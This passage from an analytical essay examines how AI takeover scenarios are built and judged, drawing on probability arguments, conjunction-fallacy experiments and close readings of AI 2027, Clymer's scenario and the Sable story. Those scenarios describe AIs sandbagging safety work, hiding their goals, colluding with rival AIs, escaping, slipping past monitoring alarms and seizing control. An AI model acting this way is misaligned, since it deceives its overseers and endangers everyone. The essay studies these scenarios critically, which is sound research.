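If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that safety measures have to work on the first try once AI can kill everyone, even a slow scenario contains an attempt that must succeed.

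In one sense this is true of many ordinary actions. Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a bottle of water, which would be a fatal mistake if the water were poisoned. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. They also sometimes get difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. The argument is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely and people learn too little from working on weaker AIs.

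Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first point at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. It isn't obvious that any single AI will ever have one, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. But the defenders may be AIs too. If only systems B, C and D can restrain system A, all four together might be able to take over, provided they can coordinate.

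Humans could also lose control without any coordination among AIs, if enough of them sought power within a limited time. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have contained the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they have much less time if it comes within a few days. In this case a first critical try exists, but nobody has planned a takeover and perhaps no single act decides the outcome.

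Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), a restatement of the argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), explains that having only one try doesn't mean everything happens at once. In 1940, German battalions crossed into France one after another, and French soldiers had many chances to fight them, but France could not return to 1929 and build its border fortifications differently.

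Yudkowsky's example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars shows that a point of no return can be undramatic. In November 1982 engineers sent the lander a routine software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact. If the one-try argument is correct, scenario writers have a reason to include a point of no return, but that point need not be an attack.

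Critics mostly dispute how much people can learn before the critical try. In remarks quoted under Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. In the same discussion, Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries but describes them in terms of the probability of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability. Marks thinks preparation with weaker AIs can substantially reduce the overall risk.

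Suppose AI development passes through five levels with a 0.2 chance of catastrophe at each. The total risk is 0.67. If work at each level makes the risk at the next level half that of the current one, the total falls to 0.34, which is the kind of improvement Marks has in mind. Yudkowsky's view is closer to four levels with a risk of 0.01 and a fifth with a risk of 0.66, because he thinks that AIs too weak to kill everyone differ too much from those that can for such work to carry over. That also gives a total of 0.67. Someone who knew only the total could not tell whether the danger was spread across five levels or concentrated in one.

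Yudkowsky thinks people will not learn enough beforehand, but he denies ever saying that they can learn nothing. Some commenters replied that his historical examples cannot show how much lessons from weaker AIs will carry over. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky's book with Soares also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves unsettled.

Passing one critical try may not be enough, because developers may go on to build a more powerful AI. If the risk starts at 0.02 and halves with every try, the total risk never reaches 0.04. If it shrinks only to 0.02/n on the nth try, the total is about 0.09 after fifty tries and keeps rising very slowly towards certainty. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay made the same point about risks that shrink as 1/n. Another commenter asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would face the same difficulty as humans,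 since it might also get only one try. That situation corresponds to a large L in the threshold model, which gives the AI a reason to wait.

### Survival stories

Forecasters can start from the ways humanity could survive AI instead of a plot about how AI destroys it, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do in *AI Survival Stories*. The paper describes four ways. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, humanity could still survive through alignment, where the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy us, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

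Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, this probability is 0.0625. An optimist who gives each a 90 per cent chance gets 0.0001, while a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets 0.66. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine for each story, but by a factor of more than 6,500 for the risk of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's figures unreasonable because each story faces serious problems.

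This method leaves open whether the AI would use a virus, an army or gradual economic pressure. But it can't replace a forecast of loss of control, because Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AIs hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives. They also consider a period of a few thousand years. A yearly risk of 0.001 becomes a cumulative risk of 0.63 over a thousand years and 0.95 over three thousand, which is one reason they doubt that oversight could protect humanity for so long.

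In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that the method sets an upper bound on the risk, because the list may be missing ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs with goals that conflict with ours might keep one another from taking over. Adding an "everything else" category would not solve the problem, since nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't thought of. Lists of destruction stories give a lower bound, because they may be missing ways to be destroyed. Dung recommends using both, and notes that if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

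Cappelen and colleagues responded in 2025 that Dung was right in principle, and were happy to add a fifth story about many competing AIs. If that story had a 30 per cent chance of working when the other four had failed, the figure of 0.0625 would fall to 0.044. They doubted that their list missed much, and compared making it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might not come. This seems too confident, because people have plenty of experience of friends missing parties but none of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

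Vredenburgh objected that the model assumes sudden catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues expect an AI accident to be one of the more likely ways to bring about a ban, so their cultural plateau may depend on a sharp turning point. Vredenburgh thinks this route to a ban is less plausible when risk accumulates, since the system may absorb each failure until it is too late for a warning to help. Cappelen and colleagues replied that one scenario can include both slow and sudden processes, because AIs might gain power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once.

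### What a gradual scenario has to assume

"Humans lose control suddenly" and "humans lose control gradually" are both less probable than "humans lose control", because each adds a detail. Probability theory doesn't determine which detail lowers the probability more. If loss of control has a probability of 0.3, sudden loss of control might have a probability of 0.25 or only 0.05, depending on how AI systems and institutions behave.

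Gradual scenarios also depend on several assumptions, although they can appear to assume less than sharp ones because they have fewer dates and no attacker. The twelve-year decline of the country whose AI systems run the grid requires that ministries keep handing over decisions, nobody trains new engineers when the old ones retire, no accident frightens the public into changing course, parliament's order fails, and no court or foreign government rescues the country. If each of these five assumptions has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the probability that all five hold is about 0.33.

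Some of these assumptions also have to hold year after year. If the country has a 30 per cent chance each year of putting people back in charge, the probability that the decline lasts twelve years is only about 0.01. A seizure of power that takes one weekend leaves far fewer chances for rescue, so slowness can make a scenario less probable. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out resistance is partly that they leave out this calculation.

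However, the years are probably not independent. Suppose the chance of reversal starts at 30 per cent but halves every year, because engineers retire and ministries lose the ability to work without AI. The probability that the decline lasts twelve years is then 0.51. At the start, the country has a 0.49 chance of reversing course at some point, but after three years without a reversal, that chance is 0.07. On these numbers, the decline has a turning point in its first three years, which a scenario focused on parliament's vote in year twelve would hide.

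## Experiments on how detail and story change judgements of probability

The best-known experiment on how people judge the probability of a scenario is about a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 undergraduates that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she had studied philosophy, and that as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent of the students chose the second option, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

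Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each statement fitted the description and reporting the fit as a probability. They called this the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit. When the researchers removed the description and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

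Training in statistics helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake when they rated the statements on a scale. But when 32 doctoral students in decision science ranked the same statements in a list of eight, 85 per cent made it. Knowing the subject did not help. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone 91 per cent of the time.

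### The forecasters in Istanbul

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two events together.

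No forecaster saw both statements, so nobody contradicted themselves. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that using separate groups also has an advantage, because someone who reads only about a suspension has no reason to take it to mean "a suspension but no invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely the two are together. Relations would quite possibly break down after an invasion, and that high probability raises the estimate for the whole story. Similarly, students gave an average probability of 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 2.2 per cent to such a flood anywhere in North America. The effect was smaller when the forecasters judged a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which they gave 0.36 per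 cent when it was paired with a dramatic rise in prices and 0.22 per cent when it was described alone. Tversky and Kahneman guess that anyone asked about falling consumption thinks of rising prices anyway.

An added detail misleads people much more often when it explains the event. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the detail was that a different man was over 55, 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake.

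Adding a motive can also make an act seem more probable. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 per cent when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind immediately.

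Scenarios in which an AI decisively defects usually include a motive. Readers may well judge "The AI locks the staff out of the data centre" less likely than "The AI locks the staff out of the data centre to stop them retraining it", although the second sentence covers only some of the cases covered by the first. But gradual scenarios include causes too, such as the money that ministries save by handing decisions to AI systems. The conjunction fallacy therefore gives no reason to think that added detail raises the judged probability of sharp scenarios more than that of gradual ones.

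Tversky and Kahneman also warn of a bias that affects some plots more than others. They argue that people who judge probability by building scenarios will judge an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. An AI takeover that goes according to plan makes one clear story, but it could fail because of a power cut, a suspicious accountant or a bug in the AI's own code, and nobody would think of all the possibilities. If they are right, readers will tend to overestimate the plan's chance of success, and may make the same mistake about a government's plan to keep AI safe.

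Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so an error rate of 85 per cent is weak evidence of how often people make this mistake in ordinary life. They also saw a good reason for adding detail. A forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation can be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. A scenario writer who names a year and a method similarly gives up some probability to be more specific, which is a mistake only if the writer or the reader forgets that the added detail makes the scenario less likely.

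### Whether a single event has a probability

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that most such "errors" break no law of probability. Many statisticians are frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a long run of similar cases, so to them a single event has no probability. The mathematician Richard von Mises, for example, thought that probability theory did not apply to the question of whether Germany would ever fight a war with Liberia.

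Gigerenzer also had experimental evidence that people treat the two kinds of question differently. He and his colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and how confident they were in each answer. Average confidence was about 0.15 higher than the proportion of correct answers, the usual sign of overconfidence. But when they asked the same people how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, the estimates were very close to the true number and, if anything, slightly low.

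The frequentist objection, strictly applied, means that a loss of control over AI has no probability, because it can't happen in a long run of similar cases. Scenario writers would then have no probability to misjudge, and critics who call a takeover improbable would be making a meaningless claim too. The objection also doesn't apply to experiments on repeatable events such as dice rolls. In one, Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they had chosen came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About two thirds of the students, with or without real money at stake, chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green, although the longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does.

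In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that Bayesians do assign probabilities to unique events and require them to be consistent, and that people's judgements of frequency can also be badly biased. They also objected that they had discovered the benefit of frequencies themselves. In 1983, they had asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group than for the first. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent did so. The rate fell to 11 per cent among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

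Gigerenzer responded in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that Kahneman and Tversky had misdescribed his position. He objected to their narrow standard of sound reasoning and to heuristics so vague that they could explain anything. The philosopher Peter Vranas (2000) thought the two sides disagreed less about the evidence than they appeared to.

Forecasters can use the frequency format without settling the philosophical question. A reader could imagine 100 countries that let AI run their electricity grids, then estimate in how many the systems refuse to hand back control, and in how many they do so on a weekend after locking out the staff. This makes it hard to judge the detailed scenario more likely than the general one, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether the first number should be 2 or 60.

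### What people mean by "probable"

Perhaps the students answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that "probable" has many everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible", and that people pick the one that makes sense in context. If the researchers meant mathematical probability, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, since the answer follows from the word "and". People assume they have been told about Linda for a reason, so they choose a meaning that makes the description relevant.

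Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. The students were then asked to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word. They offered 39 paraphrases, of which only seven were mathematical. The most common was "possibility".

In a second study, with 90 students in Salzburg, some of the students first rated how typical Linda was of each category. This was meant to stop them from reading "probable" as "typical" in the next question, since people rarely ask the same question twice. Errors fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who were thinking aloud. Twenty other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each category, and none of them made the mistake.

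This is a good explanation of many wrong answers, though Tversky and Kahneman had already found that 56 per cent of students preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller even when winning $10 depended on the bet being correct, rather than plausible.

The ambiguity is a practical problem for AI scenarios, which people often praise as "plausible". A reader who calls a takeover story "quite probable" might mean only that each event leads naturally to the next. That reader has not miscalculated a probability, but anyone who averages such answers into a forecast will be treating the story's coherence as evidence that it will happen.

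### An experiment designed by opponents

Kahneman and Hertwig eventually agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) examined a narrower ambiguity, in the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone who is either a friend or a colleague, so some people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone in either group. Hertwig expected the conjunction effect to disappear if the phrase became "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

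Each group of students saw a different description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. Groups had about 108 students in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 40 in the third. The experiments also differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, each student judged. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test online with 1,032 people and no other categories (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates.

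| Description | Experiment 1: one other category | Experiment 2: no others | Experiment 3: five others | Chandrashekar and colleagues: no others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the original experiments, Hertwig's wording removed the effect only when students judged a single category. Kahneman admitted that this surprised him completely, and suggested that people think more carefully about a description when they have nothing to compare it with. Hertwig concluded that the choice of other categories could make the effect appear or disappear. In the replication, however, the effect was about the same size with both wordings, even though participants had no other category to compare.

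Another result of the replication fit Kahneman's position less well. Participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans who were also artists, so the added detail did not raise it. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

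Other work also suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the Linda problem makes it look. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), report that between 10 and 50 per cent of people still make the mistake when researchers remove misleading features such as ambiguous wording. They attribute it to random error in people's estimates, which will sometimes put two close probabilities in the wrong order, but no more than about half the time. Veloz and Sobetska, in *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024), looked at 4,080 articles that cite the 1983 paper and found 272 with experiments on probability estimates, of which only 37 reported the data well.

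Thinking more slowly may help with some kinds of judgement. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compared judgements about descriptions of people with judgements about a game in which either one player or both members of a team must draw a chip of the right colour. In one of its studies, 76 adults made fewer mistakes with the descriptions when they thought aloud, but did no better at the game. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had found that thinking aloud made little difference on its own.

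Adding detail may not always make an AI scenario more convincing. The Linda and James problems are very similar, but only one of them produced the effect in the replication. Researchers would have to test statements about AI directly.

### Imagining an outcome

People also seem to judge an event by how easily they can imagine it happening. In a 1982 chapter, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the simulation heuristic. They asked people how a fatal car crash might have been avoided. In one version, the driver had left work earlier than usual, and in another he had taken an unusual route home. People tended to suggest changing whichever event was unusual, although the crash depended just as much on many ordinary ones. Someone looking for the turning point in an account of how humans lost control of AI might similarly pick the strangest event and overlook a routine one, such as an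 engineer's retirement.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely even when the person learns nothing new. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

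Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found the same with personal events. People who imagined being arrested, for example, thought it more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited householders who could soon subscribe to cable television. They told some of them about its benefits and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second.

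But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Imagining that they had it made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver.

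This is probably the best experimental reason to suspect a bias towards sharp turning points. A weekend when every password stops working is easy to picture, while twelve years of slightly worse parliamentary oversight are not. Readers who try to imagine both may raise their estimate of how likely a sudden seizure is and lower their estimate for a slow decline. This effect is still a guess, since nobody in these experiments imagined the loss of a country's institutions. A good writer can also make a decline easy to picture, for instance by following one engineer through her last years at work.

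### Listing the ways something can happen

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so describing the same event differently can change its judged probability. In their theory, a description's support is how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, B, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

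The important assumption is that a broad description usually has less support than its parts have in total when people consider them separately. Stanford students put the chance that a death was due to an unnatural cause at 32 per cent on average, but their estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to 53 per cent. For natural causes, the overall estimate was 58 per cent and the separate estimates added up to 73 per cent.

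Suppose "humans gradually lose control" has a support of 2 and all other outcomes together have a support of 6. The judged probability of gradual loss of control is 2/8, or 0.25. A writer then divides this outcome into three routes, through the economy, the state and the culture. A reader who considers each route separately gives it a support of 1.5, for a total of 4.5. The judged probability rises to 4.5/10.5, or 0.43, although the reader has no new evidence about AI.

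People may therefore underestimate the probability of decline when it is described vaguely and overestimate it when its routes are listed in detail. Support theory doesn't establish which estimate is closer to the truth. A list reminds people of real possibilities they had forgotten, but it also focuses their attention on each one, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Likewise, "an AI seizes power" will probably seem less likely than a list of takeover routes that includes hacking, bribery, blackmail and an engineered virus.

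By contrast, people underestimate the probability of routes that a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several of the main branches, people should have raised the probability of "all other problems" to about 0.47 to cover the missing causes, but they raised it only to 0.14. Someone who reads three takeover scenarios may likewise underestimate the probability of a kind of failure that none of them mentions.

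Listing examples can lower an estimate of probability as well as raise it. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a category a lower probability when its description listed unusual examples. They judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. Similarly, readers of a gradual scenario could think the loss of human control less likely if the scenario gives three unusual examples of it than if it gives none.

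### Experts who work through scenarios

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described tests of whether scenarios improve experts' forecasts. In exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, specialists broke broad outcomes down into more detailed scenarios and judged how likely each was. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one, as support theory predicts.

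The effect was larger for the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily see other sides of a question, than for hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their willingness to imagine many futures seems to have worked against them here, because they found something plausible in every story.

This problem is easy to check for in AI forecasting. Suppose an expert reads four scenarios that exclude one another and gives 0.3 to a sudden takeover, 0.4 to a gradual loss of control, 0.3 to a worldwide ban and 0.4 to safe and powerful AI. These probabilities add up to 1.4, so at least one is too high. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total to 1 and lowers the takeover to 0.21 and the gradual loss to 0.29. An expert who read only the takeover scenario would have no reason to suspect an error.

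Studies of scenario planning in business are more encouraging. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), reports an experiment in which scenario planning improved management students' decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as gains rather than losses. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is useful for people who are usually overconfident.

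These findings are compatible with Tetlock's. A planner who has thought about four futures may choose a more robust strategy while still overestimating the probability of each. Such overestimates matter much less in an emergency plan than in a forecast. Scenario planners also normally compare several futures, whereas a reader of AI scenarios may know only the most famous one.

### When a change becomes a turning point

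People often see a turning point in a process that has none. In *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2017), Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein studied how much evidence people need before they decide that a change is real rather than a fluctuation. People needed less evidence of decline than of improvement. A few bad results convinced them that someone was getting worse, but the same number of good results did not convince them that someone was improving.

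This suggests that readers of a gradual scenario may decide humans have lost control after only a few bad signs, and may be slow to accept evidence of recovery. They would then place the turning point too early. However, the experiments compared decline with improvement, not sudden events with gradual ones.

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, a 2025 study by Grace Liu and colleagues, comes closer to that comparison. The researchers showed people either a town's winter temperatures over many years or a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both reflected the same warming trend. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher. Follow-up experiments suggested that the record created an illusion of a sudden shift.

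Scenario writers face a similar choice. They could graph the share of government decisions that humans still make, which would slope downwards, or record each year whether parliament could overrule the AI systems, which would change from yes to no. Readers may see a sudden break in the yearly record and barely react to the graph. An honest writer would therefore have a reason to include a threshold, because people might otherwise ignore a real danger. It also means that a reader's sense of a sharp break is poor evidence that one occurred.

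Stories with more and larger turning points also tend to be more successful. *Narrative Reversals and Story Success* (Samsun Knight, Matthew Rocklage and Yakov Bart, 2024) analysed nearly 30,000 films, television episodes, novels and fundraising pitches, using the emotional tone of the language to find where a character's fortunes turned from good to bad or from bad to good. The finding is a correlation, and better writers may simply write more of these reversals.

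Popularity is also different from belief, since people can love a film full of reversals without thinking that any of it will happen. The finding fits best with the worry about selection, because an AI scenario with a betrayal halfway through will probably attract more readers than an equally well-argued one without it. But the reversals that Knight and colleagues counted could be spread throughout a story, so their result does not particularly favour a single turning point. A gradual scenario with several false recoveries might be just as popular.

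### Stories about AI

Few experiments have tested how stories about AI risk affect what people believe. The largest study is probably *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout the experiments.

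Hoes and Gilardi found that people respond to headlines warning of AI catastrophe, but a headline has no plot, and the response could be reasonable if the warning tells people something new. To test whether a turning point has its own effect, researchers would have to give people two versions of a scenario, one sudden and one gradual, with the same evidence and outcome.

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review how known biases might distort judgements about AI. They suggest that people may think AI more dangerous just after watching a film about killer robots, and less dangerous after a cheerful one. They add that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember an extinction. They recommend thinking of more possibilities than the first that come to mind. Tetlock's results suggest that people who do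 this should also check that their probabilities add up. Davies and Roy-Stang rely on existing research and propose experiments, but did not run any.

None of these studies tested people who write AI scenarios, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers, doctors and political experts, and nearly all judged descriptions written by somebody else. The forecasters in Istanbul came closest, because many used scenarios professionally, but they read a single sentence about Poland.

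Writing a scenario could make these biases stronger or weaker. Carroll's participants imagined an election result only briefly, whereas an author may spend a year imagining the same takeover, until it becomes very easy to picture. But that year also gives the author time to look for reasons why it might fail and to hear from people who disagree. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the author works.

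## Published scenarios that turn on a decisive act

If storytelling distorts AI risk scenarios, some published ones should contain turning points that serve the plot but add nothing to the argument. Three scenarios from 2025 are good places to look because each describes step by step how an AI takes control from humans: *AI 2027*, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, and the story of an AI called Sable, which is one of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

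### The vote, the loss of control and the attack

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses each of its AIs to speed up research on the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and rewarded honesty only a little, so it wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and sees OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

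An older model, Agent-3, notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its internal workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government and the company set up a joint oversight committee. The scenario branches on the committee's vote. In the "race" ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

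In the race ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials and military leaders, and according to the narrator, humans probably never again have a realistic chance of controlling their future. During 2028, Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed forces and makes a secret agreement with its Chinese counterpart. In 2029, the two AIs persuade their governments to replace them with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It serves the AIs that designed it, though the governments believe it will serve both countries. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

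The vote in October 2027, the loss of control around December and the attack in 2030 could each count as the turning point, but the argument depends on some of them more than others.

In *AI 2027*, a ten-person committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and two changed votes would turn one ending into the other. This seems too neat, but the writers needed a place for the endings to separate because they finished the race ending first and added the hopeful one later. Without the committee, OpenBrain would probably still have kept using Agent-4, since its chief executive wanted to continue at almost full speed. The *AI 2027* team also considers it very plausible that nobody would have noticed the sabotage, in which case there would have been no vote.

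Only the hopeful ending depends on the vote. If the vote is an invented turning point, it gives humans a chance they might not otherwise have had. This is what we would expect from Bostrom's good-story bias, which favours struggles that humans might win.

The argument that AI would take over depends on Agent-5. If Agent-5 obeyed people, the false peace of 2029 and the killings of 2030 would not follow. The slowdown ending comes close to testing this. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 before it can build its successor, then develops a model whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control. But this ending also brings in dozens of outside researchers and raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, so a reader can't tell how much stopping Agent-5 contributes to humans staying in control.

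AI 2027 dates the point of no return to December 2027, but nothing in the plot explains why it falls then rather than the following March. The loss of control is gradual. In December people could still probably "pull the plug" on Agent-5, and its hold over officials is still growing. The date does tell readers that the outcome was settled long before the attack.

Without the attack, humans would survive but be just as powerless. By late 2029 AI runs the factories and has captured the political institutions, while most people live on a very generous basic income. Everyone knows the AIs would win a fight. The scenario's argument for the attack is short. Consensus-1 wants land, and the goals it inherited include no concern for people. A reader who thinks an AI might keep even a slight concern for humans could accept everything up to 2029 and reject the ending.

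### Why the AIs wait

In many older takeover stories, the AI escapes from its data centre. *AI 2027* treats escape as possible but not the most likely course, because someone would eventually notice it, whereas an AI that stays and appears loyal will get to design its own successor. *AI 2027* also lists reasons this judgment might be wrong. Agent-4, the AI in the scenario, might find it hard to give a successor the goals it wants. Getting caught might do it little harm, because a company in a race might settle for hasty fixes. Copies outside the data centre could act faster, since they wouldn't need human approval.

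Agent-5 waits for a similar reason. It could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might switch it off. By waiting a few years, it would lose only a tiny part of the resources it hopes to gather in space. Under the threshold model, an AI with this much to lose from failure and this little to lose by waiting acts only when success is close to certain. The premises therefore explain the long gap between the loss of control and the attack, but not the exact date. Consensus-1 attacks when its factories run out of room, and the writers could have made the factories grow a little faster or slower.

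Clymer's scenario covers about two years from early 2025 and also has a patient AI. A company trains a model called U3 through loops of self-improvement, and U3 soon automates the company's research. People worry about its goals and about reasoning they cannot follow, but commercial and geopolitical competition leads the company to ignore these concerns. U3 appears cooperative while secretly pursuing its own goals. Once superintelligent, it takes covert control of its creators' infrastructure.

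This step is probably the point of no return for U3's creators, and they don't notice it. Without it, U3 would still be very capable, but they could switch it off, so the takeover would have to happen another way. The step follows fairly naturally from the premises that one AI is far ahead, improves quickly, and hides its goals until it is strong.

*AI 2027* relies on nearly the same premises, including competition that discourages caution and reasoning that humans can't read, so the agreement between the two scenarios doesn't count as two separate reasons to expect a takeover.

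### One night, then three years

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic lets its new model, Sable, work on hard mathematical problems overnight on 200,000 chips. Sable develops a way of thinking that the company's alarms don't recognise, and it realises that it could achieve more if it escaped. It then solves some of the problems in a way that makes the next round of training build its plan into every future copy.

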